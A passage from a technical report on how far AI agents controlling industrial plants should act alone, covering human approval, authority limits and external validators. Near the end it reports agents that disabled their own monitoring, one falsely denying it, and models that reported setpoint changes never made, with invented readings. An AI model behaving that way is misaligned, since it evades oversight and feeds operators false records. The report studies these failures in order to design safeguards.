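Perez also studied whether people or safeguards stopped AI systems that caused harm. The study used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of 1,480 reported harms and near misses run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the questions, had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently, and then settled disagreements under rules fixed in advance. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

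Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80%. Of the 241 stops, 209 were decisions by companies, infrastructure providers, courts or agencies, such as the grounding of the 737 MAX. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off within the system.

In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, someone could have used an existing stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez classified what was missing as legal if a means of stopping the incident existed but nobody had the authority to use it or require its use, and as technical if the means had yet to be built.

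| Type of harm | Legal element missing | Technical element missing | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 8% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 10% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 17% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 80% |

The physical cases are the most relevant to factories, but the sample is small and mixed. Of the 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, while 15 involved vehicles, nine involved robots and nine involved other systems. Perez had not planned this breakdown in advance. The two models also agreed about what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed less often about the type of harm.

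The 80% without a stop is not a failure rate for AI safeguards either, because a catalogue of harm will miss many cases in which someone quietly prevented the harm. Perez also did not count it as a stop when a system was withdrawn after the harm was complete, so a sudden collision will usually count as unstopped.

In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras hadn't distinguished from the bright sky, and a security robot in a shopping centre ran into a small child. Both machines could brake, but neither detected the danger in time. Torrance had the same weakness, because no instrument warned that hydrocarbons were flowing toward the precipitator. An emergency stop on a response agent is also of little use if neither the agent nor anyone else can detect the danger in time.

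Perez's catalogue contains only publicly reported incidents, and its categories don't separate factory control from other uses, so the study can't show whether a language-model agent has injured a factory worker. Even if we knew that none had, that would be weak evidence of safety, because so few of these agents directly control machinery.

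## Does human approval make it safer?

Human approval makes an agent's action safer if the person has time to check it and knows something the agent doesn't. Otherwise it mostly adds delay. Requiring approval is like requiring two sensors to both exceed a limit before a machine shuts down. It stops some wrong actions, but it also prevents a correct action if either the agent or the person fails.

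### How long an operator needs

An operator can press an approval button in seconds, but checking whether the agent is right means diagnosing the fault, which takes minutes. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, explain when their process-safety consultancy counts an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. Operators should have more than ten minutes if they must go out into the plant, and more than five if they can do everything from the control room. Either way, the time allowed should normally be no more than half the process safety time.

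On the example reactor, the trip comes exactly five minutes after the alarm, so the plant can't count on the operator to prevent it. Bridges and colleagues add up the time to notice the alarm, decide what to do and do it, and they allow five minutes for the decision alone, even when the alarm is unambiguous and the process simple. They allow ten minutes for a complex process, and they don't count on operators at all to diagnose a fault that is new to them. The ten minutes come from older research on nuclear control rooms, which suggested that operators would diagnose a fault correctly 90% of the time if they had ten minutes and 99% if they had 40. If the trip fails, the operator has longer to prevent the rupture, which comes 15 minutes after the alarm.

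Operators are often quicker in drills. At three chemical companies, staff handed operators a card describing an alarm and timed their response. Average response times for 12 tasks ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, and nobody failed in 98 tests. But seven of the averages were longer than the five minutes available on the example reactor, and the operators didn't have to notice the alarm themselves.

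Even when an operator has enough time, Bridges and colleagues normally assume a one-in-ten probability of failure on demand (the chance that a protection doesn't work when needed). *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave operators no credit for reducing risk, while others assumed that they reduced it by a factor of 100.

If an agent takes 50 seconds to choose a response, the temperature rises only 1.7 °C in that time, and the operator has about 7.7 minutes to approve the response before the trip. Under the consultants' rule, that is enough time for a simple fault but not for a complex one. In the accelerating runaway described earlier, the operator would have only about three minutes. If nobody answers, the reactor trips, which stops production but hurts nobody as long as the trip works.

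### Alarm floods

An operator handling other alarms has less time for each one. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects benchmarks from the alarm standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682 and EEMUA's guide to alarm systems. When the plant is steady, an operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. An average above two every ten minutes is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, and a console should spend less than 1% of its time in one.

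Many plants miss these targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) studied 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals. In normal operation, about a third met the target of one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter produced one to two. The remaining 40% or so produced more than two, even without an agent. An agent that asked for approval every five minutes would by itself reach the limit of two per ten minutes.

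The alarm rate can be far higher in an accident. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and part of the plant exploded about five hours later, injuring 26 people, none seriously. According to HSE's report (1997), liquid had been flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. This was about 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood.

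During such a flood, an approval request would be one message among hundreds. The accident also supports automation, because software can process 25 alarms a minute, which a person can't. But an agent at Milford Haven would have received the same false valve signal as the operators, and would have needed to compare that signal with the flow out of the vessel to detect the error.

### How approval becomes routine

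Approval can also fail on a quiet day. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's proposals is wrong and a proper check takes five minutes. An operator would spend, on average, more than an eight-hour shift checking to find one mistake. Approving without a check would nearly always turn out fine, so operators would have little reason to keep checking.

Rejecting a proposal often takes more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when correcting it took extra work. An agent may also respond to a rejection with another proposal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several requests, but the agent kept trying another approach. If an operator took the validator's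 place in the control loop described earlier, every rejection would produce a new proposal to check, and the easiest way to stop the requests would be to approve one.

The most detailed figures come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. This rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because most commands are probably harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

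Anthropic's experiment is more informative. The company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was making a case for replacing approvals with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and operators who could lose a batch or get hurt would probably be more careful. But low stakes can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were low from the beginning.

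Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Some users may have preferred a different plan, but the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A plant could therefore ask engineers to approve a whole response before any fault occurs. For the example reactor, the plan might be to start the standby pump, wait 30 seconds, close the feed valve if there is still no flow, and call someone. Engineers could study this plan for a week, while an operator asked to approve each step during a fault would have minutes at most.

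### Loss of skill

An agent that handles most faults also takes away the practice operators need to judge its proposals. Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Operators then need manual skill to take over and knowledge of the process to work out what went wrong. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be inexperienced and could make the process swing back and forth (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018). Yet people usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual actions.

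Bridges and colleagues have a formula that gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If an operator performs or practises a response n times a year, the chance of error is

0.0008 × [(250/n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n/1000)²]

multiplied by factors for stress, fatigue, poor displays and other conditions. Barely adequate time, about two-thirds of what the task normally needs, multiplies the chance of error by ten.

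| How often the operator practises | Error with normal time | Error with barely adequate time |
|---|---|---|
| Four times a year | 1.0% | 10% |
| Once a year | 2.2% | 22% |
| Once in ten years | 8.7% | 87% |

These figures assume that every other condition is good, which Bridges and colleagues say is very rare. They adapted the formula from a nuclear-industry method, and its results are too precise to take literally. But the results show why rare practice and time pressure are so dangerous together. An operator who practises once a year would be reliable enough to count as a layer of protection when given normal time to respond, but not when rushed. Regular drills can replace some of the lost practice. The US requires nuclear power plants to test operators on abnormal procedures every year, and the drills at the three chemical companies took less than 15 minutes each. The formula's second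 term also makes errors more likely when someone repeats the same response thousands of times a year, so constant approvals would be a poor way to keep operators in practice.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that approving an agent's work erodes the skills and attention that good approval requires. Operators lose situation awareness, their perception and understanding of what the system is doing, and can't regain it quickly when a request arrives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from conventional automation, chatbots and programmers' own accounts. The loss may be smaller in factories where operators still run other equipment by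 hand.

### Trusting the agent too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system and discount contrary evidence. People may follow the system's wrong advice or overlook a problem it doesn't report. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who put 80 students in a basic flight simulator. The half with only the instruments responded to events much more often than the half who also had an automated aid. *Automation*, which compared people's responses to the same events with and without an aid, attributes the missed events to the aid and not to general complacency. But it also reports that the aid modestly improved performance on the other events. For a factory, the main concern is that operators will stop watching for faults the agent doesn't report, much as the supervisors at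 Buncefield relied on alarms from a stuck gauge.

People can reject correct AI advice as well as accept incorrect advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. On the example reactor, an operator who distrusts the AI too much could reject a correct proposal to start the standby pump and so cause a trip.

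Experience and personal stakes seem to make people less likely to follow bad automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker bias or none. So most of these experiments probably exaggerate how readily a trained operator would follow bad advice, at least in familiar situations.

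A 2025 experiment is closer to the factory case. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided them into four groups of 23:

- no special support
- alarms filtered by importance
- filtered alarms and on-screen procedures
- filtered alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its consequences and listed steps to recover

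Each participant handled a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply and a failed temperature control that set off a flood of alarms. In the first two scenarios, the group with AI advice reacted and recovered faster than the group with only filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the alarm flood, AI advice didn't significantly reduce errors, but people with filtered alarms made fewer errors than people with no support. This suggests that a plant should improve its alarms before adding an agent to explain them.

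Only 21 people remained in each of the last two groups after exclusions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also compared levels of help rather than correct and incorrect advice, so it doesn't show how often operators would catch an agent's mistake.

### What a person can add

The best argument for approval is that people know things that no sensor reports. At Ajin, for example, a person looking into the robot cell could have seen the workers inside. An operator may also know that a contractor is replacing a valve or that a gauge has been sticking all week. Bridges and colleagues value operators' ability to recognise false alarms and prevent unnecessary shutdowns. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat human variability as a weakness, although their own safety measures depend on people adapting. Mitchell and colleagues add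 that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, so someone has to judge its actions while it works. On this view, a person must approve physical actions. Official guidance also generally advises keeping people involved.

Critics of approval reply that an operator with two minutes and a screen of text has little chance to use this knowledge. If the screen shows only the agent's diagnosis and the sensor reading behind it, the operator is likely to repeat any mistake the agent made. Bridges and colleagues require that no single failure can disable two layers of protection, and an approval based on the agent's own summary would not meet that rule. Time pressure may also increase automation bias, although *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the evidence for this as mixed.

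Both sides are right about different actions, and a simple calculation shows why. Let w be the chance that a proposal is wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the operator stops, and r the share of right proposals that the operator rejects or approves too late. If a wrong action does harm A and a missing right action does harm B, approval reduces the total harm when

w × c × A > (1 − w) × r × B

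Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator stops half of its wrong proposals and a tenth of its right ones. In 1,000 incidents, requiring approval prevents 25 wrong actions but also 95 right ones. Approval then reduces harm only if taking a wrong action is more than 3.8 times as harmful as blocking a right one.

Requiring approval to start the standby pump makes little sense, because an unnecessary start wastes some electricity, while failing to start the pump when it's needed can cause a trip. Approval is worthwhile for opening the feed valve, even if the operator catches only some of the mistakes. Opening the valve at the wrong moment could start a runaway, and the delay from waiting for approval only holds up production.

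### Choosing a form of review

A person can review an agent's action before it happens, during a short delay, while the agent works, or afterwards. These types of review differ most in what happens if nobody responds.

| Form of review | If nobody responds | Suitable actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | The agent does nothing | Slow and hard to reverse | Restarting a robot cell |
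| Veto window | The action goes ahead after a fixed delay | Reversible, with minutes to spare | Reducing the reactor's feed |
| Supervision with takeover | The agent continues | Frequent small adjustments | Moving the valves on a distillation column |
| Review afterwards | The action has already happened | Urgent and easy to reverse | Starting a standby pump |

Approval beforehand is the strongest form because the agent does not act if nobody responds. It suits a robot restart well, since a stopped robot is usually safe and someone can walk over and look. The request should show evidence from outside the agent, such as a camera view or a second sensor, and the operator should be able to accept, reject or change the command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon system for building agents that can either ask the user to confirm an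 action or return control so that a person can change the details or add information.

With a veto window, the agent announces what it will do and proceeds unless someone objects. On the example reactor, the temperature would rise 4 °C during a two-minute window, so an agent that proposed a feed reduction at 84.7 °C would act at 88.7 °C, more than five minutes before the trip. Proceeding without a reply avoids a needless trip when the operator is busy, but if the operator is absent, the agent is acting alone after a delay. A veto window is a poor choice for restarting machinery because workers inside a cell may not see the announcement.

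Supervision with takeover works if the operator can understand the situation and regain control before harm occurs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover, how long they take to reach competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. A plant could measure the same things. If an operator needs six minutes to regain control, supervision can't protect a process that becomes dangerous in four. Operators also need enough practice to take over well and clear permission to do so. Some operators at Yokkaichi weren't sure they had that permission.

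Reviewing the agent's actions afterwards adds no delay, but it can only prevent future mistakes. It suits actions that can be reversed, such as starting a standby pump, which the operator can switch off again. An action is reversible only if its effects can be undone as well as the command. An operator can raise a lowered setpoint in seconds, but the unreacted material that built up in the colder reactor will still be there. Reviewers should also look at cases where the agent did nothing, since a log of its actions will not include the faults it missed.

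None of these forms works for an action that is both urgent and irreversible. Engineers can either automate such an action as a fixed protective response that they have specified and tested, like the trip, or prevent the agent from taking it. Which actions need approval at a site depends on its hazards and safeguards.

A plant that relies on approval should check that people are actually reviewing the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests inserting test proposals that are wrong but harmless, and blocking them from taking effect. On the example reactor, a test proposal might be to start a pump that is away for repair. If operators approve most test proposals within a few seconds, the agent is in effect acting alone, even if its settings require approval.

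## What should an agent be allowed to do alone?

An agent should act alone only where its mistakes would do little harm and someone could undo them. Before any alarm occurs, engineers can decide which actions qualify and limit the size, speed and frequency of each one. Controllers, gateways and passwords have to enforce those limits, because a language model can misinterpret or fail to follow an instruction. An agent can have a different authority level for each action. On the same reactor, it might start a pump by itself, need approval to open a valve, and have no access to the safety trip.

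### Sorting actions before the alarm

The right level of autonomy for an action depends on whether people can reverse its effects, how quickly it takes effect and whether anyone could be near the equipment. Misra and colleagues require each proposal in their framework to include information about reversal and fallback. In the example reactor, increasing the feed is harder to reverse than cutting it, because nobody can take material back out of the vessel.

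A slow effect gives people time to catch a mistake. If the agent cuts the feed by 20%, heat production takes about five minutes to fall two-thirds of the way to its new level, because the material already inside keeps reacting. A fast effect is acceptable if the action does little harm when unnecessary, as with starting a cooling pump.

If people are nearby, that should override both other considerations. A restart that is quick and easy to cancel can still kill someone standing beside the machine, as happened at Ajin.

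### A closed list with limits

An agent should be allowed to take only the actions on an approved list. *ROSClaw* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots with language models, explains why numerical limits alone aren't enough. A speed limit on a robot's usual movement command doesn't cover other commands that move it, or changes to its settings. The system therefore blocks every command that isn't on its approved list, and an independent emergency stop can halt the robot whatever the agent does.

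Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested such limits on a real plant in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. They let two language models, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, change setpoints while ordinary software checked each command in this order:

1. Is this setpoint on the list for the current run?
2. Is the new value within its permitted range?
3. Has a person changed something on the plant recently?
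4. Does the command respect the limits on step size, on total change per hour and overall, and on the waiting time between changes?

If a command passed, the software wrote the value, read it back and recorded it. In 14 runs, it received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that wasn't on the list, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step limit.

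Joo and Kim had not told the models the limits, so these refusals don't show that the models disobeyed. Many of the requests were sensible. Eleven concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises changing together with the setpoint the agent was allowed to change. A well-informed agent will try anything it knows is relevant to its goal, so operators should expect requests beyond the list. The models still brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

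The limits catch different mistakes. With the stuck sensor described earlier, a cap of six commands an hour would only spread the agent's 20 setpoint cuts over about three hours instead of 40 minutes. The cumulative limit would stop the cuts, as long as only an operator can reset the count.

Engineers must also measure the agent's changes from a fixed value. If each command may cut the feed rate by 20% of its current value, four commands can reduce it by 59%. If the limit is instead 20% below the scheduled rate of 10 kg a minute, the agent cannot reduce the feed below 8 kg a minute, however many commands it sends.

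An agent's limits should stay the same however confident it is. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling on the consequences of any single action, separate from any confidence test. A confidence threshold reduces how often the agent acts on doubtful judgements, but confident judgements can still be wrong, and the ceiling limits the damage when they are.

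### Permission that expires

An agent's permission to act alone should expire unless someone renews it. A supervisor might grant it for one night shift. It should also lapse when engineers modify the plant or the model changes. Vyas and colleagues warn that cloud providers may alter a model without notice. They recommend keeping the model version fixed and replaying recorded faults whenever the version changes.

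Approval for a single action should expire sooner. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend tying each approval to a particular target, change and set of conditions, and checking those conditions again just before execution. If an operator approves a reactor restart at 14:00 and the cooling water stops at 14:04, the approval should lapse immediately. The agent also can't treat its memory of that approval as permission to restart the reactor the next day.

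Expiry should block new commands without reversing old ones. A standby pump that the agent started one minute before the end of the shift has to keep running. Du and colleagues also use expiry to limit control of instruments. Their agents must hold a lock to operate an instrument, and the lock expires if the software holding it fails, so a crashed agent can't keep others out.

### When less is not safer

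One-directional authority lets an agent move a control only towards safety. For example, the agent may reduce feed or heat but not raise them. A false alarm then reduces production but doesn't add energy to the process.

A drawback of this arrangement is that the agent can't reverse its own unnecessary cuts. If a false alarm led it to cut the example reactor's feed, the feed would stay low until an operator restored it.

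A more serious problem is that a lower setting isn't always safer. Less cooling water makes the reactor hotter, and less stirring can let unreacted material accumulate. At Torrance, reducing the steam let hydrocarbons flow towards the precipitator. Engineers therefore have to choose the safe direction separately for each actuator and each stage of production.

Even the right direction can become wrong if the agent goes too far. The formula used earlier for two conflicting agents gives the reactor's peak temperature if cooling fails and the feed closes at the same moment. With the normal feed of 10 kg a minute, lowering the setpoint has this effect:

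| Setpoint | Unreacted material | Peak if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 50 kg | 90 °C |
| 75 °C | 71 kg | 89 °C |
| 70 °C | 100 kg | 90 °C |
| 65 °C | 141 kg | 93 °C |
| 60 °C | 200 kg | 100 °C |

The first 5 °C of cooling slightly lowers the peak, because the cooler start outweighs the extra material. Below about 75 °C the extra material has the larger effect, so each further degree makes a later failure worse. A good rule for this reactor therefore limits cumulative cooling to 5 °C rather than permitting any reduction.

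### The example reactor's authority table

These decisions fit in one table. The numbers apply only to the invented reactor.

| Action | Authority | Limits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an operator | Alone | No cap | Does little harm if unnecessary |
| Start the standby cooling pump | Alone | Two starts an hour; none while a maintenance lock is on the pump | Works in seconds, and a needless start wastes only electricity |
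| Cut the feed | Alone | Steps of 1 kg a minute, one minute apart; never below 8 kg a minute | Works over minutes, and an operator can restore it |
| Lower the temperature setpoint | Alone, while sensors agree | Steps of 1 °C; 5 °C in total | Unreacted material builds up |
| Close the feed completely | With approval | Approval lapses after three minutes | Stops production |
| Raise the feed or setpoint | With approval | Not above normal values | Adds material or speeds up the reaction |
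| Restart after a trip | With approval | Approval lapses after ten minutes, or at once if cooling water stops | The fault may remain, and staff may be inspecting the equipment |
| Change a trip limit | Never | None apply | Weakens protection without any visible effect |
| Silence an alarm or alter a log | Never | None apply | Hides problems from people who could correct them |

Without approval, this agent can choose among three feed rates, six whole-degree setpoints and two pump states, or 36 combinations. The unrestricted agent at the start of this report had about ten trillion. Engineers can simulate all 36. By the formula above, none would raise the peak temperature beyond the 90 °C expected in normal operation. Engineers still need to test the order and timing of the changes, as well as other hazards.

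A second agent could invalidate this result. If a production agent doubled the feed while the setpoint was at 75 °C, a cooling failure would take the reactor to about 103 °C, above the trip temperature. The finance paper recommends an additional ceiling across all agents that share a model or a way of carrying out actions, because one error could affect them all at once. On the reactor, that ceiling should apply to every program that can change the feed or the temperature.

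### Authority that can shrink but not grow

An agent's authority may shrink during an incident, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) proposes that it narrow gradually as the evidence weakens. If the reactor has two temperature sensors with independent noise, the gap between their readings should have a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 °C, so a gap of more than about 4 °C would suggest that one of them is faulty.

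When two sensors disagree, a simple rule is to allow only the actions that are acceptable whichever sensor is right. Suppose one sensor shows 95 °C and the other 80 °C. Starting the standby pump helps if the first is right and wastes electricity if the second is. The agent may also cut the feed within its limit, but it may no longer lower the setpoint, because that could overcool the reactor if the second sensor is right. Misra and colleagues count holding, verifying and escalating as valid actions in such cases, so a test of the agent shouldn't penalise it for calling someone.

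An agent should keep some of its permissions when a sensor fails. The failure is often part of the accident, as it was with the gauge at Buncefield, so an agent that lost all its permissions could not act just when the plant needed a response. A program separate from the agent should compare the sensors and, when they disagree, shorten the list of actions the agent may take alone.

Nothing the agent does should widen that list. *Accountable partial understanding* says the agent "operates within the policy; it does not author it." On the reactor, the agent can't edit the authority table, reset its command count or ask another agent to send a command it isn't allowed to send. It also can't install a control program with wider permissions than its own.

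An agent should never be allowed to alter alarms or logs, because people rely on them to discover that it has exceeded its authority. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents weakened internal safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied it. Those agents were working on software, but a factory agent could misread a routine control-room instruction in the same way, such as a request to reduce nuisance alarms.

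The agent shouldn't write the official record of its own actions. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, the models reported setpoint changes that they hadn't made. In one run, an agent sent no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. The software that carries out commands should keep the log, and operators should consult that log instead of the agent's account.

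### Why limits belong outside the model

Writing the whole authority table into the agent's instructions would not guarantee that the agent follows it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) explains that a language model receives its instructions, alarm messages and maintenance notes as a single stream of text, and has to infer from the content which parts are orders. The model may therefore obey a maintenance note that is worded like an order. Training can make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because the model has no reliable way to tell where each sentence came from.

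Their alternative is a validator, like the one in the control loop described earlier, written in ordinary code without AI. It checks each proposed action, its values and the context against a written policy, and returns "allow" or "deny". Another trusted program then issues the permitted commands, so the model never sends commands itself.

The checking program always gives the same answer to the same proposal in the same context, however persuasive the model's text is. If the program is correct and every command has to pass through it, the agent can't carry out a forbidden action. Bhattarai and Vu aim for a median decision time below 50 milliseconds. The example reactor would warm by less than 0.002 °C in that time.

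This guarantee is narrow, and Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that permitted actions can still cause harm. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, adds that such a gate doesn't protect against outdated evidence, defects in the gate or a failed actuator. Someone can also falsify the readings and text that reach the agent.

Enforcing an agent's limits in software can work far better than stating them in the prompt. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a study that measured how often agents used software tools without authorisation. The rate was 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt restricted them, 4% to 37% when the prompt also listed the permitted tools, and zero when software outside the model removed the forbidden tools. The zero is almost guaranteed because an agent can't use a tool that isn't available, which is the advantage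 of enforcing the limit outside the model.

A fixed check also keeps working when the model is replaced. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent for X-ray experiments whose server makes five checks before any motor command, including limits on position, speed and duration. Four language models each ran the agent in turn, and the paper reports no failures of the motor checks in 200 tests. These tests used a simulated controller, so they show that the software blocked the commands, but they don't show that a real motor would have stopped in time.

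The most complete practical account comes from the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, where language-model agents already operate instruments. Du and colleagues treat an agent as a "fallible operator", not a safety controller. They want limits on travel, speed, exposure and command rate enforced in the equipment's firmware or control layer wherever possible, and otherwise in ordinary code around the agent's tools.

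They consider a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system the most robust place to separate reading from writing. The gateway makes every channel read-only by default and permits changes only to the few that a task requires. No change to the agent's code can lift this restriction. On the facility's particle accelerator, whose control system has a few million channels, agents mostly read data. They may change equipment only during well-defined measurement procedures, and software checks each change against a list of channels and a limit for each.

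On the example reactor, the same approach would have several parts:

- The gateway passes only three kinds of command from the agent: feed rate, temperature setpoint and pump start. It enforces the ranges, steps and caps in the table.
- The agent's account has no password for the engineering software that changes control programs, alarm settings or sensor calibration.
- The safety instrumented system has no connection through which the agent could write to it.

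Calibration belongs on this list because changing it can have the same effect as changing a limit. If someone rescaled the trip's sensor to show 90% of the true temperature, the trip would not act until the true temperature reached 111 °C, even though its limit was still set to 100 °C.

A gateway can check only the commands that pass through it. One of the facility's tool servers sends commands through a queue that refuses changes while a measurement is running, but Du and colleagues point out that this queue can't stop another program from commanding the equipment directly. Engineers should therefore enforce each limit at the last point that all commands share, as close to the actuator as possible.

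They also have to decide what happens if the gateway fails. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, rejects ordinary actions when a permission has expired, data are stale or the checking program has an error. This can also block useful actions, so a separate policy allows a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping motion or calling for help. For the reactor, a programmed rule in the local controller could start the standby pump when the water stops, even if the gateway has failed.

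### What tight limits cost

Strict limits sometimes block the right action. Bhattarai and Vu accept this and suggest that a gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, but their paper reports no measurements against that target. In Joo and Kim's temperature runs, the agent had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, but the cumulative limit allowed a rise of only about 0.5 °C. That was still enough to enter the target band, which began at a rise of 0.3 °C. Even so, one run ended after the agent kept asking for more and was refused five times in a row. The chamber had started that run unusually warm, so a looser limit might not have helped.

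The example reactor's limits leave a more important gap when the cooling pump fails while the standby pump is away for repair, as in the earlier case. Cutting the feed by 20% delays the trip by only about a minute. Closing the feed completely before the reactor reaches 90 °C would prevent the trip, because the material already inside can raise the temperature by only about 10 °C more. An operator would have about 3.5 minutes to approve the closure after the reactor reaches the agent's threshold. The process-safety consultants allow five minutes for the decision alone, so the reactor would probably trip.

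Letting the agent close the feed by itself would solve this problem, but it would also let the agent stop production after a false alarm. A programmed rule is better for a fault this predictable. If the rule closed the feed after 30 seconds without water flow, it would act before the agent had reacted. The reactor would be at 81 °C at that point and would peak at about 91 °C.

Engineers can't write such rules for faults they haven't foreseen, so under tight limits the operator and the trip have to handle those faults. Engineers can use a log of refused commands to find limits that are too strict. In Joo and Kim's runs, the 11 requests for the chilled-water setpoint would be a reason to test a combined change and perhaps add it to the list. Engineers should decide whether to add it under the plant's normal procedure for changing its controls, not while a fault is in progress.

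## How can an action be checked before it reaches the machinery?

A validator checks whether a command allowed by the agent's standing limits makes sense given what the plant is doing now. It can use fixed rules, a simulation or a second language model. In the most detailed comparison so far, validators made little difference to three of four language models but a large difference to the weakest one.

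Another approach, best known from aviation, lets a simple, trusted controller take over when the system gets too close to a limit. This can mathematically guarantee that the system stays within the limit, but only if the model of the plant is accurate and both the sensors and the fallback controller work correctly.

### Checking against fixed rules

The validator that needs the least computation compares each proposal with a description of the plant. Vyas and colleagues use it to check whether the named equipment exists, whether the plant can move from its current state to the proposed one, and whether the chosen pumps and valves fit that state. Engineers can add interlock conditions, such as the one that keeps the example reactor's feed valve shut when there is no cooling water.

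These checks take almost no time, so the agent can make many attempts. However, they don't cover how the plant changes over time. They would allow the useless setpoint cut from the earlier example, in which the cooling valve was already fully open. Engineers could write a rule for that case, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

### Simulating the action first

A digital twin can predict whether a command would work. The control loop by Vyas and colleagues, described earlier, accepts a proposed command only if the simulated plant reaches the intended state without breaking an interlock or an operating limit. The simulated plant must also recover within a set time, without overshooting too far or moving any actuator faster or more often than its limits allow.

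Simulation takes much longer than checking rules, so the agent gets fewer attempts and needs to learn more from each rejection. Vyas and colleagues recommend that the rejection message include the limit, the size of the violation and the actuator involved. "Predicted peak 104 °C, 4 °C above the trip, cooling valve already fully open" is more useful to a model than "unsafe". They also suggest stopping when the same kind of failure keeps recurring, instead of after a fixed number of attempts.

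A simulation can miss harm that occurs only if there is a second fault. If an agent cools the example reactor to 60 °C, the twin predicts a steady 60 °C but doesn't show the danger from the build-up of unreacted material. Engineers could make the twin repeat each test with a cooling failure added at the end.

### Asking a second language model

A language model can also judge the proposal. It needs neither a simulator nor a complete set of rules, and it can use notes and alarm messages. But it works from a description of the plant and doesn't calculate what the command will do. If the agent misses the fully open cooling valve, this model may well miss it too.

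Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten judges are therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of judges with this correlation would be worth more than five.

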